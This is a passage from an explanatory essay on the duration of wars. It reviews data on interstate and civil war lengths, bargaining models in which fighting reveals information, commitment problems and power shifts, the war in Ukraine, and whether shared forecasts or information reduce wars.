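| Over a year, high death rate | 10% | 86% | World wars, Iran–Iraq War |

Wars of less than a year made up 72% of the total but caused only 5% of the deaths. The deadliest wars were both long and intense. Length alone wasn't enough, since long wars with a low death rate caused only 9% of deaths. The two world wars also drew in many countries with large populations. But a long war can devastate a small country. Paraguay probably lost more than half its people in a six-year war against Argentina and Brazil in the 1860s.

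The median is therefore only partly reassuring. A government that expects a new war to end within five months will be right about half the time, but nearly all of the most destructive wars last far longer.

### Civil wars usually last for years

Civil wars last much longer than wars between states. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?*, Fearon (2002) estimated a median length of 7.4 years and a mean of 11.4 for 122 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. The median is about 19 times the blog's figure for interstate wars. A quarter of the civil wars lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least 15.

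These are estimates because 24 of the wars were still going on. Leaving those out would have made civil wars look too short, since the five longest wars in the data were among them. Treating them as if they had ended when the data stopped gives a median of 6 years and a mean of 9, which are also too low. Fearon fitted a statistical curve, called a Weibull distribution, that accounts for the fact that an unfinished war will last at least as long as it already has.

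Civil wars also vary greatly in length. The 22 that grew out of coups or popular revolutions had a median length of 2.1 years, compared with 9.4 years for the others. The median was 2.7 years in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and 11.7 years in Asia. Even the shorter kinds usually lasted several times as long as a war between states.

Some of the gap comes from different rules for when a war is over. Fearon counts a truce or peace agreement as the end of a civil war only if at least two years of peace follow. He also includes conflicts that average as few as 100 deaths a year, as long as they kill at least 1,000 people in total. A small rebellion that fades and flares up again can therefore count as one long war. If the two-year rule applied to wars between states, neither the April ceasefire nor the June agreement would have ended the war with Iran.

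The difference is smaller in Correlates of War data. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* reports an average of 3.5 years for 191 civil wars since 1946, less than a third of Fearon's mean but still 1.7 times the paper's average for interstate wars. Civil wars last longer than interstate wars on both measures, but they last about twice as long on one and about ten times as long on the other because the wars are coded differently.

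Most wars since 1945 have been civil wars, so the length of a typical recent war depends largely on how long civil wars last. Fearon and Laitin counted 25 interstate wars, and a quarter of Fearon's 122 civil wars ended within two years. Even if all 25 interstate wars had ended that fast, only about 55 of the 147 wars, or 38%, would have done so. The Correlates of War estimates for civil wars are shorter and would probably raise that share, but on Fearon's figures, the claim that most wars end quickly is true only of wars between states.

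## Do wars end because fighting reveals information?

If hidden strength can start a war, fighting may help to end it by showing each side how strong the other is. This could explain why so many wars stop before either army collapses. In *Words of War*, Min (2025) finds that just over half of interstate wars ended in talks. A government that accepts terms it could have had before the war must have changed its mind about something, most likely its own chances of winning.

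### How two sides learn while they fight

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, modeled this idea formally. Fearon treats war as a single gamble that ends the bargaining, but in Slantchev's model the two sides, A and B, keep bargaining while they fight. A makes an offer. If B refuses, they fight one battle over one objective, such as a fort or a city, and then B makes an offer. If A refuses, they fight again. Each battle harms both sides, and the process continues until they agree or until one side has lost every objective and the other takes the whole prize.

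If neither side knows anything the other doesn't, they never fight, because A's first offer is just good enough for B to accept. But suppose A doesn't know how strong B is, and thinks B is equally likely to be weak, moderately strong or very strong. A has a 70% chance of winning each battle against a weak B, 50% against a moderately strong one and 30% against a very strong one.

B can't easily manipulate what A learns from battles, because a weak army can't choose to fight like a strong one. But luck also affects battles, so A learns slowly. If A loses one battle, the probability that B is very strong rises from 33% to 47%. After three losses in a row it reaches 69%, and there is still a 5% chance that B is weak.

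A can learn much faster from B's offers and refusals, although B chooses these and may be bluffing. If both sides care enough about the future, the bargaining goes like this:

| Stage | What happens | What A learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before any battle | A makes an offer that only a weak B would accept | If B refuses, it isn't weak |
| After one battle | A moderately strong B proposes terms that A accepts, while a very strong B demands far too much | If B demands far too much, it is very strong |
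| After two battles | A makes an offer that satisfies a very strong B | The war is over |

A weak B could refuse the first offer and pretend to be stronger, but it would then have to fight a battle that it would probably lose. A sets the offer just high enough that bluffing isn't worth the risk. A very strong B makes an absurd demand because it can withstand another battle, and fighting one shows A that it isn't a weaker opponent.

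Battles still affect the terms. After B refuses the first offer, A thinks B is equally likely to be moderately strong or very strong. If A wins the next battle, it lowers its estimate of the probability that B is very strong to 38% and holds out for better terms. If A loses, it raises that estimate to 58%. This gives both sides a reason to seek a victory just before they negotiate.

According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, a war ends when fighting and negotiating have brought the two sides' expectations close enough together. It is enough for both to think, say, that side A has a 60% chance of winning. A government can therefore make peace even if it doesn't expect to lose. It can also start a war without expecting to win. For example, if side B is weak but A thinks it might be strong, A will offer better terms than it would if it knew the truth, so B may gain by fighting briefly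 and then settling.

In the model, greater uncertainty also makes wars longer. If the three possible kinds of B are almost equally strong, A gains little by finding out which one it faces, and the two sides settle at once or soon afterwards. If the three kinds differ greatly in strength, A has more reason to begin with a low offer, and a strong B has more reason to prove its strength.

### Other models of learning in war

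Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) models war as a process in which each side risks military collapse for as long as the fighting continues. One side has private information about either its strength or its costs of fighting. The other side makes all the offers and raises them after each refusal. The informed side can therefore show its strength by refusing offers, but it can't propose terms.

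In Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's 2002 model, too, only the uninformed side makes offers. The main difference is that battles use up limited resources, so fighting changes the balance of power as well as revealing it. They solved the model for two kinds of opponent and at most two battles, and later used numerical methods to study longer wars.

All three models lead to some version of the principle of convergence. Slantchev counts this in the principle's favor, because results in bargaining theory often change with the rules about who may make offers.

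*Slow to Learn*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, finds that the principle fails when one side doesn't know how much the other wants to conquer it. Fighting and bargaining then don't fully reveal what kind of opponent it faces. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, showed that even two fully informed states can end up in a costly war, so some fighting may have nothing to do with learning.

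### Does more fighting bring a settlement closer?

Slantchev tested the theory in 2004 on his list of 104 interstate wars, using one statistical model for how long the wars lasted and another for their outcomes. As the theory predicted, wars tended to be longer when uncertainty was greater. What the sides learned during a war mattered more than what they could have known beforehand. States that started wars tended to do worse the longer the fighting lasted.

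This evidence supports the theory, but not decisively. No dataset records how unsure governments were, so researchers have to infer it from other facts. And attackers may do worse in long wars simply because the advantage of surprise wears off.

Another test of the theory uses the hazard rate of settlement, the chance that two sides still at war will settle in the next short period. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, studied something close to this using a US Army dataset of 379 battles from 15 twentieth-century wars. He divided the wars into 35 pairs of opponents and estimated the chance that each battle would be a pair's last. He measured information by the number of days the two sides had spent in battle.

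Ramsay compared two versions of the theory. In one, war comes from mutual optimism, and battles gradually correct it, so the chance of peace should keep rising as the fighting goes on. In the other, some states are bluffing and give up soon after their opponents call the bluff. The remaining wars are between states that really are willing to fight, so the chance of peace should rise at first and then fall.

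The results fit the second version better. The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 or 40 days of battle and then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 days it was lower than after the first battle. It rose again only in the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted.

Wars were also less likely to end while the side that started them was winning more battles than it lost. This too fits Slantchev's model, in which early victories make an attacker slower to reduce its demands. Surprising victories and defeats had no clear effect.

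The evidence has some weaknesses. The dataset leaves out naval battles and consists mostly of wars involving Western powers or Israel. When Ramsay controlled for differences between individual wars and decades, the pattern over battle days looked the same but was no longer statistically significant.

The chance of peace can also fall across a group of wars because the ones that are easier to settle end first, even if the two sides in each war are still learning. Suppose 100 wars begin, of which 80 have a 30% chance of ending each month and 20 have a 3% chance. About 25% of the wars end in the first month. After a year only about 15 are left, nearly all from the 3% group, and about 5% of those end in the following month. The rate has fallen by four-fifths even though no single war has become harder to settle. Differences between wars could hide a rising chance of peace within each one, so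 Ramsay's results count less against the mutual-optimism version than they seem to.

*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) found more support for gradual learning. Weisiger estimated when each country's battle deaths occurred in every interstate war on the Correlates of War list, a much broader set of wars than Ramsay's. Settlement became more likely as fighting accumulated, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. A short spike in the intensity of fighting did not make settlement more likely.

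Those results make sense if governments are learning from the fighting. One terrible month could be bad luck, but a long run of bad months is harder to explain that way. However, the losses a government learns from also weaken it. A government that makes peace after heavy losses may have learned that it can't win, or it may just be running out of soldiers.

### Do losers compare themselves with winners?

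Biologists face a similar problem when they study animal fights. A weaker animal could give up because it has compared itself with its opponent, or because it has reached the limit of what it can endure. In the first case, fights should be shorter when the winner is stronger, because the loser has more reason to quit early. In the second, the loser's own strength should matter most, because a stronger loser can hold out longer.

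In *What Determines the Duration of War?*, Briffa (2014) applied this test to 44 two-state wars with a clear winner. He measured power by army size, population, energy use and a combined index of national capabilities. On the combined index, wars lasted longer the stronger the loser was, but also the stronger the winner was. Army size gave the same result.

Briffa expected the opposite if losers compare themselves with winners, so he concluded that wars are contests of attrition. But attrition doesn't fit perfectly, because the winner's power mattered at least as much as the loser's. Briffa suggests that winners may fight longer than they need to, perhaps to discourage the loser from starting another war.

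The test is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Governments know roughly how large their rivals' populations and armies are before a war begins, and can take this into account in their demands. According to the theory, they learn from fighting what these figures leave out, such as how well an army is led.

There is some evidence that capability figures leave out much of a side's strength. Min compared the share of battles that the attacking side had won with its share of the two sides' combined capabilities. On the last day of a war, the two shares differed by 32 percentage points on average. This gap could mean that battles reveal hidden strength, or that the capability index or the battle count is a poor measure.

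Briffa also left out wars without a clear winner, which are among the most likely to have ended because both sides had learned enough to compromise. He analysed winners and losers separately because their power was sometimes correlated. If strong states tend to fight other strong states, some of the apparent effect of the winner's power may come from the loser's.

### Most days of war pass without talks

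In Slantchev's model, the two sides learn mostly through offers, and each has to answer every refusal with a counteroffer. Real governments at war often don't talk at all. Min used more than 350 sources to record whether the two sides were negotiating on each day of 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, and found that they were on only 17% of the days. He counted 189 periods of talks, and about a quarter of them ended the war.

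In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, Langlois and Langlois (2011) argue that the theory should have predicted the lack of serious offers during wars. In models where the sides take turns, a side that refuses an offer has to fight another round before it can propose anything, so it has a reason to accept a modest concession now. In a real war, either side can make or accept an offer at any time. Waiting a little longer does a side very little harm, and the other side might give in first. In their model, both sides therefore insist on extreme terms until much of the war is over. Uncertainty still falls as time passes, but neither side makes the steadily improving offers that other models predict.

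The best reply is that expectations can converge even if offers don't. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* gives a different explanation for the lack of serious offers. If B accepts a fair offer, it reveals that it might have accepted less, and nothing stops A from going back on the deal and demanding more. Both sides may then prefer to fight without making serious offers. But A still learns from the fighting, and if B holds out long enough, A offers terms that even a strong B would accept. Continuing to fight can also reveal how much a side expects to gain from fighting (Fearon 2021). Langlois and Langlois also leave out uncertainty about military strength, so neither side in their model can learn about it from battles.

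With this reply, the principle still holds but explains short wars less well, because learning from battles alone is slow. Suppose that in the earlier example B is very strong and A has already ruled out that B is weak. If A learns only from who wins each battle, it will need about 36 battles on average to become 95% sure that B is very strong rather than moderately strong. Outside the two world wars, the wars in Min's data had only about ten recorded battles each.

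Governments learn more from a battle than who won it, and they don't need to be 95% sure before they settle. But a war that ends after a few battles and without talks fits the theory only if the two sides learned a lot from very little fighting.

When governments do talk, the results of recent battles help predict whether they will reach an agreement. Min measured how one-sided the fighting had been by counting how many more battles one side had won than the other over the previous 60 days.

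| | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Periods of talks due mainly to outside pressure | 23% | 67% |
| Increase in the rate at which talks begin, for each extra battle in the lead | 15% | 9%, not statistically significant |
| Increase in the rate at which talks end the war, for each extra battle in the lead | 27% | 122% |

Before 1945, governments usually began talks when one side was clearly winning, and those talks often brought peace. Since then, talks have been more common but a much weaker sign that a war is about to end, as Min (2020) found in *Talking While Fighting*. He attributes this to pressure from other states and from organisations such as the United Nations, which leads governments to negotiate even when they don't intend to settle. Across the whole period, 34% of the talks that the warring states sought themselves ended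 the war, compared with 14% of those that came about mainly because of outside pressure.

Two wars involving Turkey show the difference. In 1897, Greece and the Ottoman Empire didn't negotiate until the Turks had clearly shown they were stronger. In the 1974 war over Cyprus, outside powers kept talks going almost constantly, but the talks achieved little until Turkish forces had made large advances.

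The last row of the table is good evidence for the theory, since one-sided fighting made talks more likely to succeed in both periods. However, the increase for wars after 1945 could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to more than 300%. A losing side may also settle because it is close to collapse, even if it has learned nothing new.

Talks can also change who is winning, which Slantchev's model doesn't allow for. Min compared the 60 days before each failed round of talks with the 60 days after it. The fighting tended to shift in favor of the country that had been attacked, especially after the first round. He thinks the pause gives that country time to mobilise. If so, a government may negotiate to buy time, and its offers will reveal less about what it would accept.

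### Other reasons for short wars

Some wars are short because one side wins quickly. Uganda invaded Tanzania in October 1978, and African governments twice brought the two sides into talks that failed. By April, Tanzanian forces had captured Kampala and overthrown Idi Amin. The war ended in less than six months because one government fell, which could happen without the two sides coming to agree about their chances of winning.

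Outside pressure can also stop a war early. In May 1906, Guatemala went to war with El Salvador and Honduras. The United States and Mexico pressed all three to accept mediation, and the war ended in July, a day after talks began. The three governments may have learned something from those eight weeks of war, but two much stronger neighbours were also demanding peace.

Exhaustion is harder to separate from learning, because both become more likely as losses mount. It probably explains the end of long wars better than it explains why most wars are short. Few states run out of soldiers or money within five months, and in Ramsay's data the late rise in the chance of peace appeared only after hundreds of days of battle.

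A change of leader can also end a war. Sardinia had been losing to Austria almost continuously when its king went into exile in March 1849. His son took the throne and opened talks three days later, and the war was over by the end of the month. Weisiger found that new leaders without political ties to whoever began the war were more likely to take power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. He treats this as part of the learning process, especially in autocracies. A government may have had evidence that it was failing for months before anyone in power was willing to act on it.

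Min's data give a rough idea of how many endings learning could explain. Of his 92 wars, 38 (41%) ended in talks that the warring states had sought themselves, and these endings fit the theory best. Another 11 ended in talks due mainly to outside pressure. Including them raises the share to 53%, but some of the 49 agreements probably owed more to outside pressure or exhaustion than to learning. Some governments that surrendered outright, however, had probably also learned that they couldn't win. Learning could therefore plausibly explain why perhaps half of interstate wars ended, but it is less clear that it explains why they ended so soon.

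## Why do some wars last for years?

A war as long as the eight-year one between Iran and Iraq is hard to explain if the two sides learn about each other by fighting and bargaining, because the governments could have exchanged new offers every day. Fearon and Jin (2021) show in *Armed Conflict Bargaining* that a war can last for years, however quickly the offers come, if one side is hiding its military strength, whereas rapid offers should end the war almost at once if that side is hiding only how much the fighting hurts it.

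### Why rapid offers should end a war

The first result follows from an argument about prices the economist Ronald Coase made in 1972. A company that is the only seller of a long-lasting product would like to charge its keenest customers a high price, then cut it for everyone else. But the keen customers expect the cut. If the company can change its price from one day to the next, they lose almost nothing by waiting, so nobody pays the high price and the company has to charge the low one almost from the start. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

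In a war, A is in the company's position. Suppose again that the odds are even and only B knows whether war would cost it 10 or 30, so the least B will accept is either 40 or 20 out of 100. A would like to offer 20 first and raise the offer if B refuses. But a refusal suggests that B's costs are low, which gives A a reason to offer 40 immediately. If the next offer will come tomorrow, B loses little by refusing 20 today and waiting for 40, even if its costs are high. A therefore gains almost nothing by starting low, and soon offers 40, which B accepts whatever its costs are. In the earlier examples, A could gamble on a low offer only because it could not make a second one.

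### What changes when B hides its strength

B's strength affects what war is worth to both A and B. Suppose B would win 30% of the time if weak and 50% of the time if strong, and each side would lose 5 units of value by fighting.

| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| Least that B will accept | 25 | 45 |
| Most that A would give B to avoid war | 35 | 55 |

A strong B would refuse an offer of 40. A weak B would like to accept it, but accepting would reveal its weakness, and A would then wish it had fought. Fearon and Jin compare this to buying a used car, where the seller's willingness to accept a price suggests that the car is worth less. When B hides only its costs of fighting, A does not have this regret, because war is worth the same to A whichever kind of B it faces.

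A doesn't want to offer 45 while B is probably weak. But it also can't stay at 35 until every weak B has accepted, because a refusal would then prove that B was strong and A would immediately offer 45. A weak B would therefore refuse 35 to get 45. In the model, A's offers instead rise slowly through the range that it would regret. A has no reason to hurry, since it gains nothing if a weak B accepts, and a weak B hardly ever does.

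More frequent offers don't remove this delay. If A thinks B is likely enough to be weak, and battles themselves reveal nothing about B's strength, the longest the war can last approaches

2 × ln(1/*k*) / (*ρ* + *λ*).

Here *k* is the width of the bargaining range with a weak B, divided by the difference between what a strong B and a weak B will accept. Both sides discount the future at an annual rate *ρ*, and fighting produces a winner at an annual rate *λ*. In the example, *k* = 10/20 = 0.5. If the discount rate is 5% and fighting would take four years on average to produce a winner (*λ* = 0.25), the limit is about 4.6 years.

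If A initially thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, there is a 20% chance that they reach a deal immediately. If they don't, there is almost no chance of a deal for the next 4.6 years. In about two-thirds of these wars, one side wins before that time is up. In the rest, A then offers 45 and the war ends. The hazard rate of settlement is therefore high at first, very low for years, and high again at the end.

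Hidden strength has this effect only if it matters more than the costs of fighting. If war cost each side 10 instead of 5, A would be willing to give a weak B up to 40, which is also the least that a strong B would accept. A would not regret any offer up to 40, even if B turned out to be weak, so rapid offers would again end the war almost at once.

Fearon and Jin's own examples show how large the difference can be.

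| What B hides | Average war with monthly offers | Average war with faster offers | Longest war with faster offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its costs | 2 months | A few days (daily offers) | A few days |
| Its costs, and whether its chance of winning is 49% or 51% | 4.4 months | 3.2 months (daily offers) | 6.6 months |
| Whether the government could ever defeat it | 3.4 years | 3.0 years (weekly offers) | 8.5 years |

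The last row represents a rebellion in which fighting wastes only a tenth of what is at stake each year. Fearon and Jin consider their model too simple to fit to real wars, so these figures show only that hidden strength could make wars last this long. The U-shape is weak evidence for their explanation, because it also appears in the model when B hides only its costs, although the war is then much shorter.

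A makes all the offers in this model, but the result doesn't depend on that. The model uses the same numbers as the earlier example in which no mediator could guarantee peace. *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) shows that in such cases no bargaining procedure can guarantee a short war either. If a procedure led to quick deals, a weak B would lose little by pretending to be strong, and would also get about 45. That would leave A with 55, less than the 57 it expects from fighting.

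### Fighting without serious offers

The example so far assumes that A keeps its word once B accepts an offer. If A can break its word, B's fear of revealing weakness by accepting can stop A from making serious offers, as in Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*. In the example, if A could force a weak B down to 25 after B accepted an offer, B would hold out for 45, so A would make only offers that it expected B to refuse.

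A can then learn about B only by fighting. Suppose a weak rebel group has a 22% chance of collapsing each year, while a strong one never collapses. The government begins 75% sure that the group is weak, and will offer good terms only when that figure has fallen to 50%. If the group keeps fighting, this takes about 4.4 years, by which time two-thirds of weak groups would have collapsed. There is no chance of a negotiated settlement until then, when the government makes an offer that either kind of group would accept.

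Some real bargaining can happen at the start if a weak B would keep some bargaining power after revealing that it is weak. In the earlier example, A might make offers of up to 35 that it would be willing to honour, and then make no serious offers until it was ready to offer 45.

Many real wars look more like this than like a steady exchange of offers. Fearon and Jin cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who studied 22 important decisions about whether to end six major wars. Leaders often kept or even raised their demands after serious defeats. If mutual optimism were the only problem, defeats should have led them to lower their demands. Reiter found that one main reason was leaders' fear that a concession would make them look weak, which fits the model well. Another was that they expected the enemy to break any agreement, but that expectation could equally come from a power shift.

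### When power is about to shift

A war can be hard to avoid even if neither side hides anything. Suppose A and B both want a prize that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war costs each side 10, and the winner gets whatever the prize has left to yield. A has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance after the first year, perhaps because B's economy is growing faster or B is ahead in a technology such as AI.

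| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now, over 1,000 | 690 | 290 |
| War after a year, over the remaining 900 | 260 | 620 |
| Peace on the best terms for A that B would honour | 380 | 620 |
| A 700/300 split | 700 | 300 |

B can give A all 100 in the first year. After that, B could get 620 by fighting, so it will leave A at most 280 of the remaining 900. Peace is therefore worth at most 380 to A, far less than the 690 it expects from war now.

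Both sides would prefer the 700/300 split to war. But under that split, B would have to give A at least 600 of the last 900 after A had become too weak to enforce the agreement. B would then get 300 by keeping the agreement and 620 by fighting. A can foresee that B would fight, so it starts a preventive war while it is still strong.

An outside power could prevent the war by forcing B to keep its promise. B could also try to pay in advance. If it borrowed 310 and gave this to A in the first year, A would get 690 in total, as much as it expects from war. But A would then have to convince B that it wouldn't take the money and attack anyway.

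Smaller power shifts don't have to lead to war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 65%, peace would be worth up to 695 to A and the two sides could still agree, but at 64% it would be worth at most 686 and they couldn't. Higher war costs also make peace easier. If war cost each side 200, war now would be worth 500 to A, while peace could be worth up to 570 even with the original shift to 30%.

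### Why preventive wars are hard to stop

Winning a battle doesn't necessarily remove the reason for a preventive war. Weisiger argues that the declining side usually keeps fighting until it has prevented its decline or can no longer hope to. In 1914 Germany won a surprise victory over Russia at Tannenberg, but one battle could do little to stop the long-term growth of Russian power that Germany feared. Germany made peace with Russia only after several more years of war, when Russia gave up Finland, the Baltic states, Poland, Belarus and Ukraine.

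The country under attack may also refuse to settle. If it never intended to do what the attacker feared, it may conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement. Weisiger gives this as part of the reason the Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender in the Second World War. In the Crimean War, by contrast, Russia understood why Britain feared it and remained willing to negotiate.

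Not every preventive war is long. Weisiger counts the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive, and Iraq's army collapsed within weeks. He claims that preventive wars can be both long and intense, whereas wars that begin from mistaken optimism usually can't, because heavy fighting soon corrects the mistake.

Weisiger tested this on 103 wars since the Napoleonic era. He had no direct measure of leaders' fears, so he used the change in the two sides' relative power over the ten years before each war. His statistical models give the estimates below for otherwise typical wars that followed unusually small and unusually large changes.

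| | Small change in power | Large change in power |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| Chance of lasting more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Chance of over 100,000 battle deaths | Under 1% | About 10% |
| Chance of ending in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

Heavier fighting was followed by earlier settlements when power had changed little, but not when it had changed a lot. Weisiger expected this pattern if optimism causes many of the first group of wars and fear of decline causes many of the second. His detailed examples of wars caused by optimism are the Gulf War of 1991 and a war between Britain and Persia in 1856–57. In both, the losing side soon recognised its mistake and made concessions.

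The measure of power is crude, though. It misses the Crimean War, because Britain feared a Russian conquest of Constantinople that hadn't happened. The war between Vietnam and Cambodia also scores high, although Weisiger found no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The relationship between power shifts and destructive wars is statistically significant only when he controls for other factors, such as terrain.

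Even if the relationship is real, fear of decline may not fully explain it. When power changes quickly, each side also finds it harder to judge the other's strength. This uncertainty could have caused some of the long wars in Weisiger's data. Fearon and Jin's model allows for that possibility, but Weisiger's theory doesn't.

Fearon and Jin also point out that a simple power-shift model predicts a fight to the finish, but many wars end in a settlement. By Weisiger's count, only 28 of the 103 wars ended in conquest. This objection is weaker if power shifts are meant to explain only the few most destructive wars, rather than wars in general.

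### Leaders who cannot afford to settle

A leader may keep fighting because peace would be personally dangerous. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of winning the war and will lose power after any compromise. A compromise may be much better for the country, but the leader can stay in power only by fighting on. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued that Germany's government behaved this way in the First World War. It kept or expanded its war aims after some defeats because it expected a revolution if it settled for too little.

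Weisiger thinks domestic motives more often lead to limited wars. Leaders who fight for their own benefit have to persuade the public that the war is worthwhile, which gets harder as losses grow. His examples are the Falklands War and the war between France and Turkey in 1919–21. His data partly support this, since wars tended to be shorter and less deadly when the losing side was more democratic. He also found that partly democratic governments behaved much like autocracies, whereas Goemans had expected them to be the most reluctant to settle a losing war.

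Both accounts could be right about different leaders. An autocrat who can silence critics and expects prison or death after a defeat has more reason to keep fighting, and is more able to, than a prime minister who would only lose an election.

### Can a ceasefire make a war longer?

*Reasons for Peace* (Ramos-Mercado) presents a model in which ceasefires make wars more likely and longer. Each side knows how strong the other is, but there is a small chance that either one is obstinate, meaning that it will never compromise, perhaps because it wants revenge. A government that is willing to compromise may pretend to be obstinate, because its opponent will give in if it believes this. Keeping up the pretence means suffering greater losses during heavy fighting, so one side tends to concede sooner. A ceasefire reduces those losses, so concessions come more slowly. If the weaker side expects ceasefires,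 it is also less likely to give in before the war begins.

A longer war isn't always worse. In this model, the two sides keep moving towards a concession during a ceasefire, though more slowly, so a war with ceasefires can last longer but involve less fighting.

The evidence from real wars is less reassuring but hard to interpret. Using data on wars since the 1820s, Ramos-Mercado finds that talks held during a pause in major battles tend to be followed by more fighting. This could be because mediators arrange more pauses in wars that are already hard to end. Ramos-Mercado tries to rule this out by using changes in population and industrial capacity that the warring sides can't directly influence. But these changes could affect the length of a war in other ways. The corrected effects are also orders of magnitude larger than expected, which is another reason for doubt.

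Military aid can also prolong a war. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of air defence weapons that help B only if it is already strong enough to use them well. A strong B then demands more, and a weak B has more to gain by pretending to be strong. Training that helps only a weak B can also lengthen the war, unless it makes a weak B and a strong B so similar that A stops trying to tell them apart. In the same model, strong sanctions on both sides shorten the war because A loses more by fighting to test B's strength.

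### What is keeping the war in Ukraine going?

Researchers have applied nearly all of these explanations to the war in Ukraine. Sticher's *Why a Settlement in Ukraine Remains Out of Reach* treats Putin's apparent miscalculation as a textbook example of imperfect information. Journal of Democracy's *Why Ukraine Shouldn’t Negotiate with Putin* adds that he misjudged his own forces as well as the Ukrainians. Smith (2024) argues that an expected power shift helps explain both governments' decisions before the invasion. According to Brussels School of Governance's *Bargaining with Blood*, each side also sees Ukrainian sovereignty as indivisible. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) applies Goemans's work, in which battlefield events change each side's demands, worsen commitment problems and interact with domestic politics.

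Putin's original misjudgement of Ukraine's strength probably can't explain why the war is still going on, because by early December 2026 he had had more than 1,700 days of fighting to learn from. But new weapons and foreign aid keep changing the strength of both armies, which gives each side new things to hide and misjudge. The war may also be continuing for a different reason than the one that started it.

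The latest negotiations between Russia and Ukraine fit several explanations for why wars last. When the two countries met with the United States in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, they agreed to a large exchange of prisoners. They made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026) reported that Davyd Arakhamia, one of the Ukrainian negotiators, still thought a deal was possible before the end of the year. On 7 December, the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round of talks before the year ended.

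A commitment problem could produce this result. Each side can check that it is getting its prisoners back, but neither can check now whether the other will honor a security guarantee years later. Fearon and Jin's model could also produce it, because exchanging prisoners reveals little about how much territory a government would give up, while conceding territory reveals a lot. Domestic politics could produce it too, since a leader who would lose power for giving up land can still gain popularity by bringing prisoners home.

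A security guarantee that both governments trusted would partly test whether fear of a broken agreement was prolonging the war. If they kept fighting anyway, that fear would be an unlikely explanation. But if they made peace, this wouldn't show that a power shift had been the obstacle, because in Fearon and Jin's model a trusted guarantee also makes peace easier when the problem is hidden strength. A weak side can accept an offer without fearing that its opponent will then demand more.

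## Would better forecasting prevent wars?

If two governments agreed on how a war between them would go, they would have one less reason to fight it. Suppose a war between A and B over a prize worth 100 would do 10 worth of damage to each side, and mutual optimism rules out a deal because each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning. If both then trusted a forecast that gave A a 60% chance, any split that gave A between 50 and 70 would seem better to both than war.

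The forecast wouldn't have to be very precise. With these costs, the two sides can reach a deal as long as the chances they give themselves add up to no more than 120%. So AI forecasting could prevent some wars just by correcting the worst cases of mutual optimism.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they rate at 60% happen about 60% of the time. Two calibrated forecasters can still disagree. A government that wins half its wars could be calibrated by predicting a 50% chance every time. Its rival could also be calibrated but give different odds for a particular war, because it knows about a weapon that the government doesn't. To agree, the two sides need the same information as well as good judgement.

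### News of the cannons at Constantinople

Medieval sieges can help test whether better information leads to settlements. Attackers almost always negotiated with defenders first, since neither side wanted a siege. By the early 1440s gunsmiths could make cannons that broke through castle walls, but Europeans disagreed about how useful they were. According to one treatise, capturing a well-defended castle or city took 248 cannons. In 1453, the Ottomans used no more than 70 to take Constantinople, whose land walls had held for a thousand years.

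In *Learning When to Fight*, Tchaouchev (2025) asked whether sieges became rarer in the places that first heard the details of Constantinople's fall in 1453. News travelled slowly enough to make this comparison possible, and the first Greek refugees from the city didn't reach England until 1455. Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463. He used the cost of transport from Constantinople to estimate when each Catholic diocese heard the news, then compared how the number of sieges changed after 1453 in nearer and more distant dioceses.

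Dioceses one standard deviation closer to Constantinople had about 0.9 fewer sieges each over the next five years, a 94% drop. Over ten years they had 0.97 fewer, an 80% drop, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. So nearly all of the difference arose in the first five years, as one would expect if more distant places heard the same news later.

The size of the effect is uncertain. These figures come from comparing dioceses in the same state in the same year, with further controls, but Tchaouchev's simplest comparison implies a fall of only about half over either period. The estimates are also based on just 73 dioceses for the shorter period and 131 for the longer one.

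Other events may have contributed. Sieges declined in Italy and eastern Europe, and the main Italian states made peace at Lodi in 1454. Comparing dioceses within the same state should remove much of their effect, but perhaps not all, because a peace treaty matters most where armies have been fighting.

Tchaouchev gives two reasons why the news would reduce sieges. Attackers and defenders now had the same evidence about what cannons could do, so they were more likely to agree on how a siege would end. The news also showed that attackers had a large advantage, which made the defenders' secrets less important. A hidden month's supply of food matters little if the walls will fall in a day. A forecast that put two rivals' chances close to even could still help them agree on the likely outcome, but it wouldn't make their secrets less important.

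### Satellites that everyone knows about

More recent evidence comes from spy satellites. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that two states were significantly less likely to have a dispute with heavy casualties if either had reconnaissance satellites, and especially if both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they add that the result holds after accounting for power, distance, alliances and rivalry.

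Satellites may help prevent wars, largely by making surprise attacks harder. An attacker knows that its rival can see its preparations, and a country that sees no preparations has less reason to strike first out of fear. That would reduce the advantage of attacking first, even if satellites did little to settle disagreements about who would win.

It is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the satellites, because many of the early owners, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, also had nuclear weapons, which could deter serious disputes on their own.

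Early and Gartzke expected the spread of commercial satellite images to make major wars rarer still. But Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 after such images had shown its forces gathering around the country for months. The images did not show how well those forces would fight or how hard the Ukrainians would resist.

### How one more report can raise the risk

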